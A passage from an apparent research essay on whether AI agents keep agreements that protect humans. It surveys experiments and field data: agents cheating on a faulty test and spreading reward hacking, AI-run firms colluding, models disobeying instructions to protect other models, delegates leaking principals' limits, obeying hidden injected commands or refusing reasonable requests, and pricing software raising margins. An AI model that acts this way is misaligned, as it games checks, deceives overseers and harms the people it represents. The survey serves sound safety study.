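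Sanctions worked much better when a program imposed them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that each chose how much to make of two products. Such firms can collude without communicating if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival, and customers then lose the benefit of competition. The researchers compared no regulation, a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions, and an automatic regulator that monitored public market data and could warn, fine or suspend firms. They ran each condition 90 times, using three models in same-model and mixed pairs.

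Severe collusion occurred in half of the unregulated runs and in 5.6% of those with the regulator. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. The regulator checked for some of the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those signs rather than to stop colluding. Even so, the customers' position resembles that of humans more closely than anything in the other experiments, because the customers were outsiders whom cooperation between the agents could harm. A rule protected them only when it was enforced, and the firms could neither change nor overpower the program that enforced it.

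### How rule-breaking spreads

In the simulated market described by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, selection removed careful arithmetic from a population of agents that never saw one another. Agents that can see one another may drop a rule much sooner, by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to tailor code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

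Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' work. An automatic check marked any code in the record that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example of cheating to follow, a third of the team members broke the rule. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

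Further experiments changed what agents saw next to the cheat. The figures below come from three of them, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a colleague's warning | 82% |
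| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and many cited such acceptance in their written reasoning. They can also copy the method from the record, even if a reviewer rejected the cheat. Catching a violation may therefore not be enough if other agents can still see how to commit it.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

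Warnings greatly reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents pointed out the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after the same three rounds. In a smaller experiment where agents could see one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Honest agents that set a good example without giving warnings could increase cheating, because others saw them fail. When six colleagues had submitted correct code that failed the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

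The cheats did not multiply or outgrow anyone, so this process differs from competitive erosion, but the two could reinforce each other. If those who keep a norm see others prosper after dropping it and copy them, the norm could disappear long before those who dropped it first outgrow the rest. The timing of the warnings suggests that objections work best before an authority has treated the first violation as acceptable. A control such as the Airlock would be less vulnerable to the spread of cheating, because it blocks a forbidden action however many others have tried it.

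The habit of cheating didn't always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Digital minds with lasting memories, or trained on earlier accepted work, might carry such habits further, but this is still an open question.

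An accepted cheat raised cheating in all five OpenAI models and in two smaller open models, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another 2026 experiment, an earlier Claude model copied colleagues' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. These results therefore don't establish a fixed ranking of developers.

Agents may also pick up excuses from one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised test with seven models. After a colleague's message in favour of cheating, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described it as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the colleague was silent. The agents were also instructed not to discuss their task in the team's chat. Those told that humans or software were monitoring the chat broke this instruction 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the others.

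In another 2026 study, models disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other models. This kind of loyalty could help digital minds keep agreements with each other but make their agreements with humans less reliable.

### How far the results apply to future digital minds

Current language models learned about cooperation from people. Their training data contain a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the models they tested did best in that game. Training may also have influenced Glass's results. When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other would, so their documents allow both to share or both to keep everything. The language model chose sharing, but a digital mind with a different history might not.

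The agents also play for points, and their goals come from a few lines of instructions. They are sensitive to wording, since a single sentence about acceptance could raise cheating from 6% to 44%. A mind with lasting goals of its own might care less about wording and more about what it could win. It might also recognise when it is being tested and keep its contracts only then.

About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one model, as did all of Ng and Shen's. Identical agents tend to share weaknesses, so whatever leads one to break a rule is likely to lead the rest to break it too. The mixed groups in *CoopEval* are a better guide to a society of minds from many developers. But if copying is so easy that a few successful models come to dominate, the single-model experiments may be more realistic.

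Exact percentages from these experiments go out of date quickly. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason were the worst free-riders. A year later, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without such reasoning defected just as consistently when no institution stopped them. Counterexamples last longer, such as the finding that some models keep a rule when alone but break it in a group, which means that testing members one at a time cannot establish that a group will keep a norm.

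None of these experiments combines the conditions that matter most for humans. A closer test would give agents a rule that protects outsiders but leaves the agents somewhat worse off, let the highest-earning agents multiply, and allow agents to write binding contracts. If agents from several developers wrote the rule into their contracts without being told to, that would be some evidence that digital minds might include humans in a peace.

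## Experiments with AI delegates that bargain for people

Humans decide slowly and have no source code for digital minds to read. They could still join agreements among digital minds by sending a delegate, an AI system that negotiates for a person or group. Other parties could check which software the delegate runs and rely on its commitments, even if they would not trust a human's word.

Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes an optimistic view of using AI delegates in everyday disputes. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. The essay proposes that AI could remove most of these transaction costs by giving everyone a personal advocate. The advocate of a family whose child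 has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the family's street, and each truck's agent would either pay or take another route. Agents for 10,000 residents could almost instantly form a coalition to bargain with a factory.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents could make many new kinds of trade practical, but warn that the overall result may be poor even if each person gains by using an agent. They expect people to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act on them faithfully. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also envisions agents that represent people faithfully. Experiments have begun to test these qualities, mostly in shopping and small trades.

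### What people gained

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, then bargained for them with a $100 budget, without asking them to approve any deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude and were trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat.

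*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared AI delegates with AI assistants that leave the decisions to people. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played one game with an advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on players' plans, and one with a delegate that acted without needing players' approval. All three ran on the same model.

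Unaided groups in an earlier experiment captured about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to a delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Players who bargained for themselves also gained when others used delegates, so the delegates do not seem to have exploited them.

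In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, two of the models came close to the best possible outcome. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 businesses to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

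The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A delegate may therefore get a poor deal because of how someone else designed the market. If digital minds ran the market, they could decide which offers a human's delegate saw and in what order.

### What a stronger delegate wins from a weaker one

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of its market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for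 $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides, the average price was about $1.42 million. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, it paid about 2% more, or roughly $30,000. Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. Three weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1 for 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did, and GPT-3.5 sold for 14% less.

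The models in these comparisons are all fairly similar in capability. A human's delegate might face a much more capable digital mind, and the human might be just as satisfied with the result.

Better instructions can help too, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once it accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had requested. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between agents in a competition with 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the entrants' instructions differed. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more. The overall winner prepared at length before bargaining and hid its reasoning from opponents. Its instructions went far beyond a request to be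 friendly or tough, which may explain why they mattered more than those in Anthropic's market.

A person may also receive lower offers simply because an AI is bargaining for them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled as human offered about 3.3 points to partners labelled as human and 2.4 to partners labelled as AI agents. When the AI label described an agent acting for a person, the offers were about 3.2 to humans and 2.5 to AIs.

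People can test whether a delegate is a weaker negotiator than its opponent without understanding how it works. A tester gives two models the same case, has them swap sides, and compares the prices they negotiate. But this only works for opponents the tester has access to, and a digital mind might keep its best negotiator private.

### Misunderstanding what the person wants

One Anthropic employee's agent correctly guessed the employee's taste but bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned, which the agent didn't know about. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two sources of such mistakes: people cannot state all their preferences, and agents may misinterpret the ones they do state. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, commuting time and dozens of other things.

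A treaty with digital minds would be like buying a house on behalf of billions of people who disagree. A delegate might secure a generous income for everyone but trade away political rights that nobody had thought to mention. If everyone used the same delegate, they could all lose the same right. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) warns that automation can repeat systematic errors across many transactions.

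To test how well a delegate understands a person's preferences, the person could choose one deal from each of 100 pairs of concrete deals while the delegate privately predicts each choice. The pairs should include unusual trade-offs, such as more income in return for less say in decisions. A high score would show that the delegate can predict what the person wants, but not that it will try to get it for them.

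### Being deceived

A negotiator's most valuable secret is usually the worst deal its principal (the person it represents) would accept. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how revealing this limit affects the outcome. Liu programmed an opponent to offer exactly the limit if the delegate disclosed it. A careful rule-based delegate captured 70% of the available gains on average. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero.

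Liu then tested 17 language models on refunds, medical bills, rent and similar disputes. The models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. When the opponent hid an instruction in a message, such as to accept its offer, the models obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal. These figures probably overstate the present risk from the best systems, because Liu tested only models with public weights and limited or switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The scripted opponent was also harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to use a limit they have learned.

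But newer models have similar weaknesses. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget during a rental negotiation and changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements. In *Magentic Marketplace*, several weaker models made extra payments to businesses that used fake awards and reviews or hid commands in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the entry that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make opponents reveal their positions.

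Making a delegate more secretive can also make it refuse its own principal's reasonable requests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models for both leaking secrets and refusing such requests. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused too many requests. Special instructions and extra training each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills.

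Simple software can check for leaks. A verifier puts distinctive false details in the delegate's instructions, such as an invented account balance, and searches its outgoing messages for them. The verifier can also plant fake commands and see whether the delegate obeys them. Some leaks are harder to find, because a series of concessions can reveal a bargaining limit even if no message states it.

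### Siding with other AIs

A delegate might understand its principal perfectly and still favour the other side. In Anthropic's market, one agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a gift for itself, with its principal's permission. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". The sale was harmless, but that delight had nothing to do with the seller's interests.

More serious evidence comes from the 2026 experiment in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models. The extreme case is the merger in the scenario *AI 2027*, where both countries' AIs bargain for themselves while their governments believe the AIs represent them.

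A verifier could give a delegate the same negotiation several times, changing only whether the opponent appears to be a human, a different AI or a copy of the delegate. If the delegate gets worse terms for its principal when the opponent appears to be an AI, that would suggest bias. The verifier should also record every message between the agents and search for private channels.

### How humans could know that a delegate is theirs

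People send a delegate because they cannot judge the digital minds on the other side. But if the delegate is capable enough to judge those minds, people may be unable to judge the delegate either. They could ask a second AI to inspect the delegate, but they would then have the same problem with the second AI.

Past behaviour helps up to a point. If a delegate stays loyal in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of betrayal in negotiations like those is probably below 0.3%, because a delegate that betrayed its principal 0.3% of the time would pass them all with a probability of only

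0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%.

These tests are useful for a service that negotiates a million phone bills. They would not reliably predict how a delegate would negotiate a treaty that settles who owns the solar system, because that would happen only once and a disloyal delegate could tell it apart from a test.

Humans might do better to use delegates that they don't have to trust completely. They could do this in several ways.

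Humans could hire delegates from different developers and reward each for finding traps in the others' drafts. Suppose each of three delegates has an 80% chance of reporting a trap. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it or stay silent is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they always fail together, the chance is 20%. Delegates that share training data, or that all prefer a world run by AIs, would be closer to the second case. The method works best when humans can confirm a trap once a delegate points it out.

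Krier expects market competition to remove disloyal agents because customers will leave them. *Project Deal* weakens this argument, since people who got worse prices didn't notice. Customers would need published comparisons of results, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that developers may learn to do well on such benchmarks without serving people better.

People often pay human agents a percentage of the sale. An AI delegate that wants resources could work on the same terms, but a rich opponent could outbid its principal. Suppose the delegate receives 1% of whatever it wins for humans, and a fair deal would give them 100 units. If it settles for 60, it loses only 0.4 units of pay, while the opponent saves 40. The opponent could bribe it with 1 unit and still gain 39. Holding the pay in escrow for decades would discourage deals that fail early, but a bribe could still be larger than the pay.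 Tying pay to results also requires a measure of success, and lasting political standing is harder to measure than a price.

**Narrow mandates.** A person can tell a delegate which offers to accept, which to bring back for approval and which always to refuse. Liu's delegates had such mandates but still agreed to terms or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, one small model exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Instructions alone are therefore a weak safeguard. Proof-carrying contracts could block forbidden actions whatever the delegate tried to do, but they can't make it bargain well within its limits. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and neither better instructions nor a guard written in code raised its rate of faithful success much.

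Humans could insist on ratifying the final terms. This would have caught the duplicate snowboard. But it might lose some of the benefits of delegation, since the players in *Choose Your Agent* often changed or ignored the advisor's suggestions and went back to cautious, equal swaps. Those players had only 60 seconds per turn, though, and spent about 10 of them waiting for the AI. People ratifying a treaty could take months if the other parties agreed to wait.

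Ratification protects people only if they understand what they are approving, and a disloyal delegate could write the summary they rely on. A safer procedure would limit the treaty to a short text, have rival delegates search it for loopholes, and publish their objections before the vote. Humans could then reject any clause whose consequences nobody could explain to them. They would miss some good deals this way, but they could recover from that more easily than from a bad deal they couldn't reverse.

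These measures work best together. If people must ratify a deal but have no rival reviewers, they depend on one account of it. Rival reviewers help little if the delegate can sign before they report. None of these measures would protect humans if all the available delegates were secretly on the same side and humans could not understand the trap.

### Making human promises credible

Digital minds would have the opposite worry, that the humans behind a delegate might change their minds even if the delegate verifiably meant its promise. Suppose a company asks an AI to reveal flaws in its own safety training, in return for computing time five years later. Once the company has the information, it has little reason to provide the computing time. The AI cannot read the managers' intentions, and it cannot sue if the law treats it as property.

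Cleo Nardo proposed in 2025 that legally bound human proxies could fill this gap. The company would put its promise to the AI in a contract with people who act as the AI's proxies. If the company refused to pay, the proxies could sue it. They would also be legally required to use the payment as the agreement specified. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's plan to let AIs make contracts themselves, this would not require the law to recognise AIs as parties.

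The AI would still have to trust the proxies, much as humans have to trust their delegates. The company could appoint people who were secretly loyal to it, or show the AI a forged contract. Having several independent proxies would reduce the risk of disloyalty, and a public register of contracts would reduce the risk of forgery, provided the AI could consult the real register. The company could also place the computing time or money with a third party at the start, so that delivery didn't depend on winning a lawsuit.

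A court can bind a company more reliably than it can bind the government that controls the court. Krier makes a similar point about rulers, who cannot easily commit to not abusing their power later because no outside authority enforces contracts against them. Nardo's proposal therefore best suits promises by companies and individuals while human courts work. If digital minds later became the stronger side, they could enforce human promises themselves, and humans would be the ones needing protection from broken agreements.

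### Skill and leverage

Even a loyal and brilliant delegate can only bargain with what the person it represents has. Suppose a truck's owner would save $10 by sending it down a family's street, and the fumes would do $6 of harm to the family. If the family has a right to clean air, the owner must pay for permission. Any price between $6 and $10 benefits both sides, so a poor delegate might get the family $6.50 and an excellent one $9.50.

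If the truck's operator has a right to use the street, the family would have to pay the operator to stay away. The family would pay at most $6 and the operator wouldn't accept less than $10, so the truck drives through, and the family bears the harm however well its delegate negotiates. In the first case, negotiating skill was worth up to $4.

Krier recognises that starting rights determine who ends up richer, and leaves existing law and democratic politics to set those rights and the state to enforce them. Krier also suggests free delegates for poor people, which would narrow the gap in bargaining skill but not the gap in what people own. Likewise, if humans no longer had work, property or a veto that digital minds needed, a better delegate would not give humans anything to trade, so their rights would have to be in place before the bargaining started.

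## What software agents already in use show

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the agents' goals and opponents, and the agents had nothing of their own at stake. Companies also use software agents in real markets, where customers pay the prices the software sets. These programs are much simpler than the digital minds that might make treaties, but some of them already coordinate at the expense of people outside the arrangement.

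### Pricing software

Competing programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages if each can see the other's price and react quickly. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,600 a day until its rival matches the cut. If the rival takes a week to respond, the undercutter gains €4,200. Even if both then charge the low price for ten days, the undercutter loses only €4,000, so the cut is still profitable. If software matches the cut after an hour, the undercutter gains only €25 and then loses €400 in a single day of low prices.

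Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without reading each other's code, making promises or being programmed with that strategy. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) cites simulations in which programs that learn from experience came to charge high prices and to punish price cuts for a limited time. Other combinations of algorithms made competition stronger, so theory alone isn't enough to predict what pricing software will do in a real market.

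Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the effects of pricing software at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

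Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a station with unusual local demand might be more likely to buy the software and also have unusual margins. To account for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that headquarters was encouraging adoption. They then estimated the software's effect using only the variation in adoption that this encouragement explained.

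Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, that would add about 3 cents. The 2020 draft of the study, by Assad and others, gave lower figures of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets. The 28% figure still appears in surveys such as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

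The software didn't help stations with no competitors, which it should have done if it had simply forecast demand better. The stations' behaviour also suggests coordination. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see the algorithms or tell whether rivals had bought the same one. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

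People can also undermine this kind of coordination. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. When participants could hand over the decision entirely, prices were higher at first, but prices fell in later games as people overrode the algorithm or undercut other people's algorithms. However, software developers say that most petrol stations that adopt pricing programs let them run without human intervention. Digital minds that nobody could override might keep prices high for longer than firms whose managers are tempted to cheat.

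### What the law can reach

Regulators have made the most progress where competitors share one program. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026. The department's proposed terms require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data when it sets rents, to train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and to accept a monitor. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that several American states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

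American courts have reached different results in two cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same company. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected claims against hotels in Las Vegas. The hotels had not agreed with one another to use the software or promised the vendor to follow its recommendations, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). In July 2026 another appeals court revived a case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an agreement to fix prices through the shared software. That ruling doesn't decide whether the hotels colluded, according to Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*.

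Legislators have also begun to act. Since January 2026, California has restricted pricing algorithms that competitors share, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* (2026). But a federal court has blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting algorithms, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports.

The German stations may have achieved higher margins without shared data or an agreement. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a company doesn't break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. A law that only bans agreements could also fail to cover digital minds that squeeze humans out by watching and copying one another. Making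 their behaviour public might not help, since the German price data that let researchers detect the higher margins also let the programs monitor their rivals.

### What a blockchain contract can bind

Pricing programs coordinate through the threat of retaliation. Agents could instead put their promises into smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the promises automatically. A smart contract is stored on a blockchain, a shared record of ownership that many computers keep in matching copies, and all the computers run it in the same way. It can hold the deposits that back a promise, so the parties don't have to trust one another or a court.

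The contract directly controls only what the blockchain records, such as digital money. It can't detect whether somebody delivered food or cut off a city's water, so it relies on an outside data source, called an oracle, to report such events. Whoever controls the oracle can trigger or prevent the penalty. Honest mistakes are also costly. Xia and colleagues mention a misconfigured oracle that led to a $1.78 million loss at the lending service Moonwell.

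A blockchain also reveals little about the agents that use it. It can enforce a spending limit or an expiry date and check that an agent holds the right key, but the AI model behind that key may be completely opaque.

### The DAO

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, reversed an outcome that a smart contract had allowed. The contract ran The DAO, an investment fund without managers. Thousands of people put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. Under the fund's terms, the code itself was the agreement and overrode any description of it in words.

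On 17 June an attacker used a flaw in that code to take about 3.6 million ether. Investors could withdraw their share, but the contract sent the money before reducing their recorded balance. Each time a payment arrived, the attacker's program requested another before the contract could reduce the balance. Every payment followed the code, and an anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that this made the ether a legitimate gain.

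The code also stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In an informal vote weighted by how much ether people held, 87% favoured intervening, though voters held less than 6% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved the ether into a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused to switch and continued the original record as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

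A commitment on a blockchain is therefore only as firm as the determination of the people running it to leave the record alone. That determination can still be quite firm, because reversing the theft took a month of argument and split the community, and few users would accept that over a small contract. But digital minds might have much more at stake in a treaty than Ethereum's users had in The DAO, which would give them a stronger reason to rewrite the record.

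Whether this helps humans depends on who runs the computers. Humans who ran most of them could undo a contract that turned out to harm people. But if digital minds ran most of them, they could cancel a contract that protected people, and humans who stayed with the old record might find nobody else honoured it. The rescue also depended on a delay. If a contract had paid the attacker in money that could be withdrawn at once, or had launched a weapon, the users could not have reversed the result. Agreements that affect humans could include a waiting period before any large or irreversible action, long enough for people to notice and object.

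### Registries for agents

Agents that have never interacted also need a way to judge one another. ERC-8004, a standard that reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, defines three public registries for this purpose. One gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from the agent's clients, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work, including evidence from remote attestation.

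The validation registry would be the most useful for credible commitments, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of it on a main network by 13 May 2026. The paper found many registered identities and ratings on the three busiest networks, but most of the identities had no working service behind them, and most of the reviewers appeared to be groups of fake accounts, with one party controlling each group.

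| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents that list a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Registration continued to grow. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks in early August. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 networks by 1 September. The counts differ even for Ethereum alone, at 29,172 and 50,657, so neither total reliably measures how many agents exist.

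Ratings are a poor guide because they are cheap to fake. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.3 cents on Base. Shen and colleagues found that one address had written every rating on one of the smaller networks. In *CoopEval*, language models made poor use of accurate records of their partners' behaviour. Agents that rely on these registries would also have to cope with inaccurate records.

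Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit to register an agent, or proof that each reviewer is a distinct person. With a $10 deposit, a thousand fake identities would cost $10,000, which might deter a small fraud but not a rich digital mind. Proof of personhood would let humans rate agents but exclude digital minds. Digital minds also make it harder to define a fake reviewer, since a thousand reviewers might be real copies of one mind, all with the same interests.

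The sums that agents pay one another are tiny. Over 30 days, Jin and colleagues recorded 11.64 million payments on the Base blockchain through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments totaled $639,049, or about 5 cents each. Shen and colleagues followed one program that handles such payments and found that the number it handled fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. Their count leaves out payments that bypass the program, so agents may still be paying one another in other ways. Activity figures can also be misleading. Most of the money the program ever handled moved on a single day in December 2025, and at least 42% of that day's total was the same dollars passing from one account to the next.

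Few agents take part in collective decisions. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects that combine blockchains with AI agents. Only ten described agents as taking part in governance, for example by voting, and none reported using agents to check whether a community had carried out its decisions.

### Coordination that nobody planned

In 2026, investigators reported that AI agents had used public web pages to share answers with one another (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that simple copying accounts for most of the pattern. Agents can evidently help one another without a contract, a registry or an instruction to cooperate. But copying gives an agent no reason to keep cooperating once that puts it at a disadvantage, so it isn't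 a commitment.

### What field data add to the experiments

Experiments often assume away problems that agreements face in practice. The software in *CoopEval* carried out every contract, while The DAO's investors discovered that the code could be wrong and that the network's users could overrule it. At the petrol stations, coordination raised the prices real customers paid, which no laboratory has shown, and nobody had told the programs to play a game. The result is consistent with the experiment in which AI-run firms divided markets between them until a regulator stepped in.

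The causes are much harder to isolate than in an experiment. Vaid could add one sentence to an agent's instructions and measure the change, but nobody assigned pricing software to German petrol stations at random. The estimate is sound only if a brand's encouragement affected margins through the software alone. If headquarters changed its discounts or its pricing advice at the same time, those changes might account for some of the 15%. The registries raise a more basic problem, because one owner can hold many identities and an identity may not correspond to any agent.

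These agents also own no property and seek no political terms. Pricing software raises margins for the station's owner, who can switch it off, and an agent's digital wallet holds money for whoever deployed it. Customers or tenants hurt by coordination among programs can turn to courts and regulators, which are far more powerful than the programs. Field data therefore can't show whether digital minds that owned property and could defend it would respect human property, or would offer humans any part in the rules they made.

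## Great-power agreements that divided the lands of excluded peoples

In a 2019 comment on *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared future AIs to the European colonial powers. Those powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully.

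Kokotajlo imagined a Native American forecaster who reasons as Hanson does about AIs. The forecaster argues that because Europeans have laws that keep the peace among themselves, the tribe should register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. That forecaster would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expected that AIs would likewise compete, perhaps even fight, and still leave humans out of whatever deal they reached. Four agreements made between 1494 and 1885 can be used to test the comparison.

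### A line across the Atlantic

After Columbus returned from the Caribbean in 1493, Castile and Portugal both claimed lands across the Atlantic. Pope Alexander VI granted Castile everything beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. The Portuguese king wanted more room, so his envoys negotiated directly with Castile's. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494, the two crowns moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Castile took the west and Portugal the east, and each had to hand over any land its ships found on the other's side.

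The people who lived in these lands had no part in the talks and did not know about them. France and England weren't parties either. The French king Francis I reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him, and both countries ignored the line.

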